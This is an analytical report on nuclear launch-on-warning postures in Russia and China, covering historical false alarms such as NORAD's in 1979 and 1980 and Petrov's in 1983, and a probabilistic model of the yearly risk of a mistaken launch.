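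Reports of strikes on Russian "radar stations" often concern radars that aren't used for missile early warning. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (November 2026) describes attacks near Ust-Luga on radars that were part of the port's air defences. Losing them makes it harder to stop drones, but it doesn't prevent Russia from detecting a missile attack.

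After damage to a missile-warning radar, Russia's leaders might trust the remaining sensors less and wait for explosions, or they might see the damage as preparation for a larger attack and be more inclined to believe the next alarm. Russian doctrine at the time of the 2001 book allowed leaders to consider a first strike after an attack on key parts of the warning system. The 2020 doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt nuclear retaliation as one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the 2024 attacks.

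### What Russian doctrine leaves open

President Putin said in October 2018 that Russia's nuclear concept did not include a preventive strike and that Russia would respond once its warning system had established that missiles were heading for its territory. He called this *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, the term that Khromov reserved for a launch after the first explosions, although the scenario sounds like launch on warning. Podvig also thought the remarks looked like launch on warning, but advised treating them with some scepticism.

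The doctrine that Putin approved in 2020 is more explicit. Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking its territory or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", including aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, once they cross the Russian border. Podvig agrees that this wording clearly allows a launch based solely on warning data.

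The texts allow Russia to launch on warning, but they don't state whether it would prefer to do so or wait, and they don't define reliable data. A cautious president could decide that data are reliable only after a detonation. The statements may also be meant to keep an attacker guessing, as American governments tried to do with Moscow.

The best evidence that Russia still plans for launch on warning comes from Dvorkin, a former director of the missile forces' research institute. He wrote that both Russia and the United States continued to plan to launch on warning of a massive attack, and that leaders could decide to do so before any enemy missile had landed. He thought no sensible leader would launch immediately on a report of one or several missiles, but he was less confident about decisions made under stress in a crisis.

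Podvig infers that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same, because the conditions that led Soviet planners to prefer waiting have not changed. This is convincing about geography, since Russia's radars still stand near its own borders. The inference is less convincing about missile survival, because Soviet planners could wait only if they expected enough missiles to survive an attack. Whether Russia can expect that today depends on how many submarines and mobile launchers it keeps hidden and how well the United States can find them.

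## China's early-warning counterstrike

For most of its nuclear history, China planned to ride out an attack and retaliate later. It stored its warheads apart from its missiles. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, this would have delayed retaliation by hours or possibly days. Chinese doctrine held that a state able to strike back after an attack did not need early warning. The U.S. Department of Defense now thinks China is acquiring an "early-warning counterstrike" capability, which it describes as similar to launch on warning.

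The older posture reflected how China's first leaders thought about deterrence. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Hui Zhang (2026) quotes Premier Zhou Enlai as saying in 1957 that the nuclear force "should not be large". A year later Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. If a few bombs on cities are enough to deter, only a few have to survive, and it hardly matters whether they arrive the same day or the next. American planners, by contrast, wanted a fast launch partly because they were aiming at bombers and missiles that might soon be gone.

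Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. According to CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*, this commits Beijing to using them only in response to a nuclear attack. The armed forces seem to train accordingly. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Cheng's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2025), found that missile crews practise launching after an enemy nuclear strike, in simulated radioactive contamination.

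This force never gave China a secure second strike against the United States. Zhang argues that China built it mainly against the Soviet Union and stopped expanding it in the 1980s, once it could hit Soviet cities. The United States was then close to being an ally, and China could barely retaliate against it. As late as 2019, China had about 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States.

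### What the Pentagon reported

Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs in three desert fields, near Hami, Yumen and Ordos. Researchers outside government found them in satellite images in 2021. China has also been more than doubling the number of silos for its older, liquid-fuelled DF-5 missile, to about 50.

The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, released on 23 December 2025, gives the most detailed public account of what these silos are for. The Pentagon had apparently not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the Pentagon as writing that China "probably made progress" towards an early-warning counterstrike capability in 2024 and would probably keep refining it for the rest of the decade. Most of the supporting claims are estimates too.

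| Subject | What the Pentagon reported | Its degree of confidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | They can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre in three to four minutes | "Reportedly" | How often they give false alarms |
| Ground radars | They can confirm the satellite alert and add data in time for a launch | "Probably" | Whether a launch would require their confirmation |
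| Loaded silos | More than 100 contain missiles of the DF-31 class | "Likely" | Whether the missiles carry warheads |
| Purpose of the loaded silos | To support early-warning counterstrike | "Very likely" | How many would be on alert |
| December 2024 launches | China fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre | Stated as fact | Whether ordinary crews could do the same after a real warning |

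The 2024 launches are the strongest evidence. The Pentagon took them to show that China can quickly fire several missiles from silos. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had noted a similar test in September 2023. But launching on warning also depends on satellites, a leader who can be reached and an order that arrives in time. If the crews knew in advance when they would fire, the exercise tested only the last few minutes of the process.

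Whether the silos are loaded is harder to check. Matt Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists regularly examines commercial satellite images of the three fields but had not found enough evidence to corroborate the Pentagon's figure of more than 100. Korda allows that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications. There was a small clue in September 2025, when China paraded a vehicle carrying a canister marked DF-31BJ. The J probably stands for *jing*, Chinese for "well", the word the armed forces use for silos.

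A missile loaded in a silo may not be ready for use, because it may lack a warhead. Cheng cites a 2024 estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China had fitted about 24 warheads to missiles. If most missiles in the new silos lacked warheads, China could not launch them on warning. The estimate is older than the Pentagon's count, so the two may not conflict. In 2024 the Pentagon reported that the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, could keep some units at heightened readiness while others stored launchers, missiles and warheads separately.

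Analysts disagree about the purpose of a test in September 2024, when China fired a DF-31B from Hainan Island about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific. It was China's first ICBM test over the open ocean since 1980. Decker Eveleth, of the research organisation CNA, suggested that the crew may have been simulating an early-warning counterstrike. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) explains that the Pentagon saw the test as practice for a crisis in which China might fire missiles into empty ocean to warn an opponent. A single launch isn't enough evidence to show which interpretation is right.

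In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (2025), David Logan and Phillip Saunders, two American specialists on Chinese forces, conclude that China already has all three elements needed for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture, including suitable warning systems and alerted nuclear forces. Their judgement is about capability. It is much harder to tell from the Pentagon's evidence whether China would rely on an early launch if it believed an attack had begun.

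### The minutes available to Beijing

If the Pentagon's figures are right, Chinese leaders could learn of an American ICBM launch about four minutes afterward. The missiles would take roughly half an hour to arrive. If Chinese crews could get their own missiles to safety seven minutes after a decision, as RAND estimated for Minuteman, leaders would have about 19 minutes to assess the alarm and decide. If they waited for radar confirmation, which comes after 15 minutes in the American case, they would have eight. If submarines fired missiles that would arrive in 15 minutes, Chinese leaders would have about four minutes and probably couldn't wait for the radars.

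These figures are rough because nobody outside China knows how fast its crews work. Hans Kristensen, who works with Korda, expected an early-warning counterstrike to leave only a couple of minutes for deliberation.

China's known warning radars are all on its own territory, in Xinjiang, Gansu, Heilongjiang, Zhejiang and Shandong, so like Russia's, they would detect incoming missiles late. The silo fields are well inland, so radars near the coast might detect missiles from the Pacific somewhat before they reached the silos. Chinese leaders would still depend on satellites for the first part of the flight.

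Outside analysts disagree about whether China would insist on dual phenomenology, a rule that both satellites and radars must detect an attack before anyone may launch. Korda thinks the Pentagon's description implies a system like the American and Russian ones, which use radar to confirm what satellites detect. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that the Chinese posture probably lacks this safeguard. The two views may be compatible, since a country can have both satellites and radars without having such a rule.

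Richter and Tom think that Beijing would rather reduce false alarms with better technology than with political or regulatory checks that take up the few minutes available to respond. They report Chinese interest in combining data from different sensors and optimism that artificial intelligence could identify real attacks, but they consider automated retaliation unlikely.

### What Chinese texts say about launching first

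Chinese military writers discussed early launch years before anyone found the new silos. The clearest passage is in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science in Beijing. It says China could launch quickly after "truly ascertaining that the enemy has already launched nuclear missiles against us", before the enemy's warheads had exploded or done any damage. This report calls that launch on warning. The textbook adds that circumstances must allow such a launch and that it must be necessary. Cheng quotes the passage from a translation by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body.

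Engineers at the Rocket Force's university then studied how to build and evaluate such a system. In papers published between 2016 and 2020, they called early-warning counterstrike a "new form" of active defence that would strengthen deterrence and spare China from having to absorb a nuclear explosion before responding.

The 2020 edition of the textbook no longer mentions early-warning counterstrike. It emphasises that the missile force should stay on fairly high alert in ordinary times and launch soon after receiving an order. Cheng infers that China wants a faster force without committing itself to firing before the first incoming warheads explode. The omission is weak evidence for this, since the editors may have thought the subject too sensitive by then or wanted to avoid questions about no first use.

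It is also uncertain how far such writings reflect what China's leaders think. Gregory Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, warns that military texts do not necessarily express or determine the leaders' views. Tong Zhao doubts that nuclear experts have much influence on decisions under Xi Jinping. But the authorities restrict debate about nuclear weapons, so they presumably did not object strongly to what the Rocket Force engineers published. The texts are good evidence that the military has taken early launch seriously for more than a decade, but not that Xi has decided how he would use it.

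Kulacki also noted that Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said in 2019 that launch on warning would violate no first use and called on all nuclear states to abandon it. But the 2013 textbook had claimed that firing before an enemy warhead exploded would not violate the pledge. The Rocket Force papers seem consistent with the textbook, since they describe the counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike.

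The disagreement is about whether a nuclear attack begins when the enemy launches its missiles or when the first one explodes. China can fire back on warning without breaking its no-first-use pledge only under the first interpretation, and only if the warning is correct. If China launched because of a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons, whatever its leaders believed at the time.

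China's November 2025 white paper on arms control does not settle whether the Pentagon's claim about early-warning counterstrike is correct. The government repeated its promise of no first use "at any time and under any circumstances" and said it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". It also said it was improving its forces' survivability, early warning, command and control, and "rapid response". Liang notes that this falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim. A state that meant to retaliate only after an attack might still want better warning, for example to disperse its mobile missiles or move its leaders to safety.

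Cheng finds no sign that China is abandoning its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and expects its leaders to reconsider only if they face an existential threat. This seems the more plausible view. Faster forces make the promise easier to break, but they also let China respond more quickly to a real attack, and its exercises still assume that the enemy has struck first.

### Fear of a disarming strike, and other motives

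In Zhang's account, China changed its nuclear force because after 2011 it came to see the United States as its main adversary, and the existing force could not guarantee retaliation against the United States. American counterforce weapons might destroy many of China's missiles, and missile defences, which may soon include the planned Golden Dome, might stop the rest. Chinese leaders decided the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Zhang concludes that they kept their old standard, a reliable ability to strike back, but applied it to a more capable opponent.

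At least one forecast supports this view. In 2020, *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, an occasional paper from an Indian institute, argued that American advances in precision strike, surveillance and missile defence might lead China to adopt launch on warning. The argument predates the discovery of the three silo fields, so it was not devised to explain them.

American policy has given Beijing reason for concern. Tong Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, points to debates among American scholars about "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm an adversary's nuclear forces, and to the official emphasis on damage limitation. Officials in Washington regard damage limitation as a sensible aim for a country with superior weapons, but in Beijing it looks like preparation for fighting a nuclear war. Zhao adds that American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation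 if it is losing a conventional war. Each side can therefore see its own preparations as a response to the other.

Artificial intelligence has become part of this fear. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Military researchers warned that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States might cut its decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. If Zhang's dates are right, China decided on its larger force well before these studies appeared, so fear of AI probably did not start the build-up, though it may be a reason to continue it.

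Other specialists also see continuity in China's aims. Fiona Cunningham argues that Beijing still wants to prevent nuclear coercion and be sure of retaliating, and has changed only the means. Li Bin, a Chinese physicist and arms control scholar, finds that China's nuclear force still has only a limited ability to retaliate. He suggests that China is strengthening the force because Beijing believes American decision-makers are undermining strategic stability. Henrik Stålhane Hiim observes that Beijing sees American missile defence and nuclear programmes as aimed directly at China, while Washington sees them as a response to threats in general. He, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan have also studied how mixing nuclear and conventional forces makes each side's defensive measures look threatening to the other.

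Tong Zhao gives more weight to politics. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he listed China's growing interest in launch under attack, as the US officially defines it, among developments that raised doubts about whether its nuclear aims were still limited. According to Semafor's summary of his more recent view, the build-up came largely from Beijing's belief that its perceived weakness had invited American assertiveness. On this account, Beijing wants to make Washington less confident in its overall dominance, and a larger arsenal may help even if the old one could have survived an attack.

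Chinese state media have openly made a similar argument. After a submarine missile test in July 2026, Global Times' *The stronger China's strategic nuclear forces are* (2026) predicted that China's growing nuclear forces would "fundamentally shatter the dangerous notion" that military superiority lets one side exert pressure at will. The editorial describes a purpose broader than surviving a first strike, though it is not a war plan.

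China's arsenal is not yet large enough to support the belief of some American officials that China wants parity with the United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads, while the United States has around 3,700 and Russia around 4,300, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, but it found that production had slowed in 2024, and it has not repeated its projection of 1,500 by 2035 since 2022. Zhang thinks parity is impossible, but Logan and Saunders think China might eventually seek it if its leaders decide that a great power needs a much larger arsenal.

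The argument that China wants nuclear options for coercion or limited war is based on other weapons. The Pentagon says China is probably seeking warheads with a yield below 10 kilotons and names two accurate regional missiles that could carry them. Such warheads would do little to protect China against a disarming strike, but they would be more useful in a war over Taiwan, either to threaten the United States or, as Cheng suggests, to deter it from using small nuclear weapons first.

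Early-warning counterstrike fits nearly all of these motives. China would want it if it feared for its missiles, but also if it wanted to threaten Taiwan without risking an American first strike in return. The posture is therefore weak evidence for Zhang's explanation over the alternatives. The timing, the emphasis on survival and the military writings all support Zhang's explanation of why China wants to launch early, but they are less useful for judging how large an arsenal it wants. Zhang also relies on Chinese sources, and Tong Zhao thinks many senior officials and experts in China do not know the government's nuclear strategy.

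Zhang expects the size of China's build-up to depend heavily on which counterforce weapons and missile defences the United States builds. If status or political leverage matters more to Xi, American restraint would have less effect.

### Why China wants several ways to retaliate

China is adding early launch partly because its new silos cannot move and their positions are public knowledge. Its force already includes mobile missiles and submarines, which are supposed to survive an attack without a quick decision to launch.

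Suppose that 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles, and that the United States, not knowing which ones, attacks every silo with two warheads that each have an 80% chance of success. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example, only four missiles survive on average. The attack uses 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. The 220 empty silos therefore greatly increase the number of warheads needed, but they do not save many missiles. A successful early launch would save the 96 missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy.

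Launching early also doesn't require hiding the missiles. If American surveillance became good enough to find mobile launchers, or if submarines proved easier to track than China hoped, China could still launch its silo missiles before the attack arrived. If the warning system failed or Xi refused to act on it, China would still have its mobile missiles. If China is unsure which part of its second strike is weakest, it has a reason to pay for all of them.

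Submarines are a less reliable alternative for China than they have been for the United States. Kristensen and colleagues believe the missile tested in July 2026, which flew more than 7,200 kilometres, was a JL-2. From waters near China, that distance is enough to reach Alaska or Hawaii but not the continental United States. Global Times reported that some analysts thought the missile was the newer JL-3, which has a range of more than 10,000 kilometres. The Pentagon estimates that the JL-3 has already replaced the JL-2 on China's submarines. Zhang still counts the sea-based force among the main limits of the build-up.

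China is also preparing its land forces to fight on after an attack. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, 2026) describes satellite images of more than 80 pads near the silos that mobile missile launchers and air-defence batteries might use. The images also show bunkers and possible sites for communications, command and electronic warfare. According to one analyst, the construction covers thousands of square kilometres of desert. Some of it could also support a quick launch, but a government that expected to launch all its missiles before an attack arrived would have less reason to build it.

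In a Chinese state television documentary, Cui Daohu, an officer in a Rocket Force engineering unit, called missile positions China's "strategic trump cards". He said they could withstand attack and support a counterattack, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026). The Croatian newspaper article *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (Jutarnji list, 2026) called his remarks the first public comment on the silo project by a source tied directly to the Chinese state since 2021. Cui's description fits China's official policy of retaliation, as expected from an officer on state television. But he also said that each finished position let China deploy more strategic weapons and have them ready for combat sooner.

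The pads, mobile missiles and submarines suggest that China wants early launch as one option among several. So far its position looks more like that of the United States, whose leaders say they need not use the option, than that of a state with nothing else to rely on. That could change if Beijing lost confidence in its mobile missiles and submarines.

### Faulty lids and doubtful officers

Corruption has damaged the force that would carry out an early launch. The Pentagon reported that corruption had contributed to "malfunctioning lids installed on missile silos", a problem that Bloomberg first described in January 2024. A state planning to ride out an attack might have hours to deal with a stuck lid, but under launch on warning the missile would probably still be in its silo when the attacking warhead arrived.

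Xi has removed two Rocket Force commanders, several of their deputies and other senior officers. In 2023 he put navy and air force officers in charge, and he later removed the new commander as well. Erickson highlights the Pentagon's judgement that the removals "may be raising questions among leadership about force readiness". The investigations could produce a more reliable force in the long run. Xi visited a missile brigade in October 2024, his first known visit to the Rocket Force since the allegations surfaced.

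In the meantime, the purges complicate any plan that depends on speed. Early launch works best if crews have missiles with warheads attached and can act on an order within minutes, but a leader who doubts his officers may prefer to keep the warheads in storage. Cheng also expects Xi to avoid delegating launch authority in advance, because Xi has concentrated power in his own hands and appears to distrust the armed forces. If Xi alone could order a launch, the silo crews would get no order after an attack that killed him or cut him off.

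China has also had little time to learn how its warning system behaves. Cheng counts three Chinese satellites that are believed to watch for missile launches, though China describes them as communications satellites. American and Soviet officers spent decades learning what could fool their sensors, and had some frightening false alarms in that time. Chinese officers may have had false alarms too, but none is publicly known. Beijing has so far shown no interest in a launch-notification arrangement with Washington, though one would remove a source of error.

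### Conventional missiles that look nuclear

Warning satellites can't show what kind of warhead a missile carries. Cheng lists mistaking a conventional missile attack for a nuclear one as a risk of an early-warning counterstrike. A war over Taiwan could produce many ambiguous warnings. Chinese leaders would have to judge whether missiles heading for the mainland were nuclear, and whether they were aimed at the silos or at the airfields and ports supporting the war.

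China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, adds to the confusion because it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and crews can reportedly swap them quickly in the field. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 216 DF-26 launchers in 2024, half of them with a nuclear role. If the United States attacked these launchers to protect its ships and bases, it might unintentionally destroy nuclear weapons, and Beijing could mistake a conventional campaign for the start of a disarming strike. According to David Logan, American analysts tend to assume that China mixes its nuclear and conventional forces on purpose, but Chinese experts often do not see it that way.

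American leaders could face the same uncertainty. The Pentagon now lists a conventional version of the DF-27 as a fielded weapon with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, enough to reach part of the United States. If China fired several during a war, American satellites would detect long-range missiles launching from the Chinese mainland, and the president might have to judge before they landed whether they carried nuclear warheads.

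A Chinese military text from 2004 suggests how a conventional war might become a nuclear crisis. It lists conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, major cities and political centres among the situations in which China might lower its threshold for making nuclear threats. The text still upholds no first use, and Kulacki thinks the passage may be a bluff to deter conventional attacks. When it appeared, China had no means of launching on warning, so an American commander could treat the threat as mostly rhetorical. If China now has 100 silo-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, a conventional strike on one of its warning radars could make Chinese leaders fear that they would soon be unable to launch those missiles.

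## False alarms and the chance of a mistaken launch

The American and Soviet warning systems raised false alarms from their earliest years. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. More false warnings came during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, though few people outside the military knew of them for many years. Each false alarm could have led to a mistaken launch, in which a leader fires because he wrongly believes his country is under attack. An accidental launch is different because nobody orders it. Montoya and Kemp recount in War on the Rocks that in January 1984 a computer fault made it appear that a Minuteman missile was about to launch itself, and security troops rushed to park a truck on the silo lid.

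### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup command post showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Nobody could reproduce the failure afterwards. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one.

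The alarm led to a threat assessment conference, the last stage before the president joins. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president on board. Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning, and bomber crews boarded their planes. Officers stood the forces down because the satellites and radars themselves had detected nothing. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that NORAD needed only three minutes to find and correct the error, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that satellites had not confirmed an attack after six minutes.

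The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually describe the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, whereas the November one came during the working day. The June fault also replaced zeros with twos, which could have produced the figure of 2,200, though not 250.

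That fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, twos appeared at random among the zeros. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. The command's duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed ICBMs. A little later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

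Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different data. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference had its own checklist, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

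Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but this time the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference, according to a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). In July Harold Brown told Carter that the suspect chip could not be made to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, blamed poor management and inadequate computers. Testimony by GAO (1985) added lax test procedures.

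NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. They were less sure that the same officers would have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. This was plausible, since one of the only four threat assessment conferences NORAD held between January 1979 and June 1980 followed a real Soviet training launch. In that launch, in March 1980, one of four submarine missiles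 seemed to be on a threatening course.

Another of the four, in October 1979, began when a coastal radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes the same false alarm. The Pentagon told Odom that a missile had been launched off Oregon, and he later said this made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

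### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 came at a tense time. A secret American review later concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). On the night of 26 September, a computer at the satellite-warning centre reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later it reported several more, enough to count as a missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's visual picture showed no launches. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

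Podvig lists Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in the tense autumn of 1983, an American first strike would not consist of a handful of missiles, and the satellite system, in full service for less than a year, had given false alarms before. A commission that reported to the defence minister found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

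Podvig doubts the standard account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. In that account, Petrov's superiors would otherwise have believed the computer, and the leadership would have retaliated. But the computer's alarm had apparently gone up the chain automatically as far as the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there considered acting on it, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false whatever Petrov said. Even if leaders had believed the alarm, they could at most have sent the preliminary command, not a launch order.

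On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, and a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any launched from that site before. A rocket that climbs that high comes down roughly 20 to 25 minutes after launch, so the alarm could not have lasted much longer than that.

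The next day President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear suitcase to confer with military leaders. His statement became the basis of the standard account, in which a Russian president came within minutes of firing. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, called it the only known alarm that led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Podvig thinks the consultation probably never took place. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that the suitcases were active that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after.

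Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, concluded that in both 1983 and 1995 "nobody would have launched anything based on just an alert". His account of what happened is persuasive, but his view of what could have happened depends on leaders waiting for explosions before launching, which Blair doubted. Podvig also attributes some of the officers' calm to the warning system's poor reputation. That protection would weaken as the system improved, because officers who trust a system are less likely to dismiss its rare false alarms.

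The Soviet military had other false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the missile forces, and only one obeyed. This record is reassuring about the danger of false alarms, but less so for a state that might need its crews to respond to a real attack within minutes.

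### How far to believe an alarm

Petrov judged the alarm partly by how likely an attack had seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this should make. Suppose a satellite system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If p is the chance of an attack that day before any alarm, then after an alarm

P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p))

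In quiet times p might be 1 in 100,000. The chance that the alarm is real is then only about 9%, even with a very good system, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms. In a severe crisis p might be 1 in 100, and an alarm that looks identical on the screens would have about a 99% chance of being real.

The table adds a radar system with the same invented error rates, and assumes that its mistakes have nothing to do with the satellites'.

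| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | After a satellite alarm | If the radars also detect missiles | If the radars detect nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | Over 99.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended when officers saw that the sensors had detected nothing. In quiet times, that kind of evidence is almost conclusive. But on these figures, if a leader's satellites reported an attack during a severe crisis and the radars did not, there would still be an even chance that the attack was real.

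A single fault that affects both warning systems is worse, because the second system's confirmation then adds no evidence. Montoya and Kemp point out in War on the Rocks that the simulated attack of 1979 included the data needed to make the launches look authentic. A leader who treats two reports with a common cause as independent will be far too confident that an attack is under way.

Official procedures also changed with the level of tension. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) cites Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two gave it high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false signal from either satellites or radars could be enough. NORAD also worried about sabotage and jamming, and in a nuclear crisis it would treat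 the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

Bayes' rule supports giving intelligence some weight, but less than a radar track. A crisis can last for weeks without an attack, whereas a good radar almost never detects missiles that aren't there. The president might also count the crisis twice, if it had already raised NORAD's confidence and he then used it again to judge what the enemy was likely to do.

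### From alarms to a yearly risk

A simple model gives the chance of a mistaken launch in a year as

serious alarms per year × share still unresolved when the leader must decide × chance that the leader then fires

Suppose a country has two serious false alarms a year, one in 1,000 is still unresolved when the leader must decide whether to launch, and the leader launches in one of ten such cases. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 2 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or about 1% over 50 years.

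Only the first of these inputs has much evidence behind it. The United States had no threat assessment conferences in four of the seven years from 1977 to 1983 and two in each of the others, though NORAD stopped publishing its figures in the mid-1980s. The second input is much harder to estimate because failures are so rare. If a country has had ten serious alarms and resolved them all in time, the true failure rate could be one in 1,000 or one in 20. A common statistical method, which starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives an average estimate of one in 12 after ten successes. Using that figure in the model raises the risk over 50 years from 1% to 57%. Ten successes are too few to determine which is nearer the truth.

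There is even less evidence for the third input. Nobody knows how a president would act on an unresolved warning, perhaps including the president.

Multiplying three averages also treats the inputs as unrelated, but a crisis can raise all three at once. Forces move around and set off more alarms, officers may accept weaker evidence, and the leader expects an attack. Suppose that for one week the alarm rate doubles, one in 100 alarms stays unresolved, and the leader would fire in half of those cases. That week would add about twice as much risk as the other 51 weeks of the year combined.

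### What the published models found

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American policies, which they called launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each policy, their method gives the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States could not respond to a real attack, either because its command system had malfunctioned or because the attack had destroyed part of its forces. The two risks can then be weighed against each other. They described their treatment of force survival as "very crude", which is a serious limitation because the case for early launch depends on how well the forces would survive an attack.

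In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence from alarm to launch using NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that under a launch-on-warning posture, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They did not estimate how often such crises happen, so their result is not a yearly risk. The Cuban missile crisis ended without such an attack, but a single case is weak evidence against a probability of one half.

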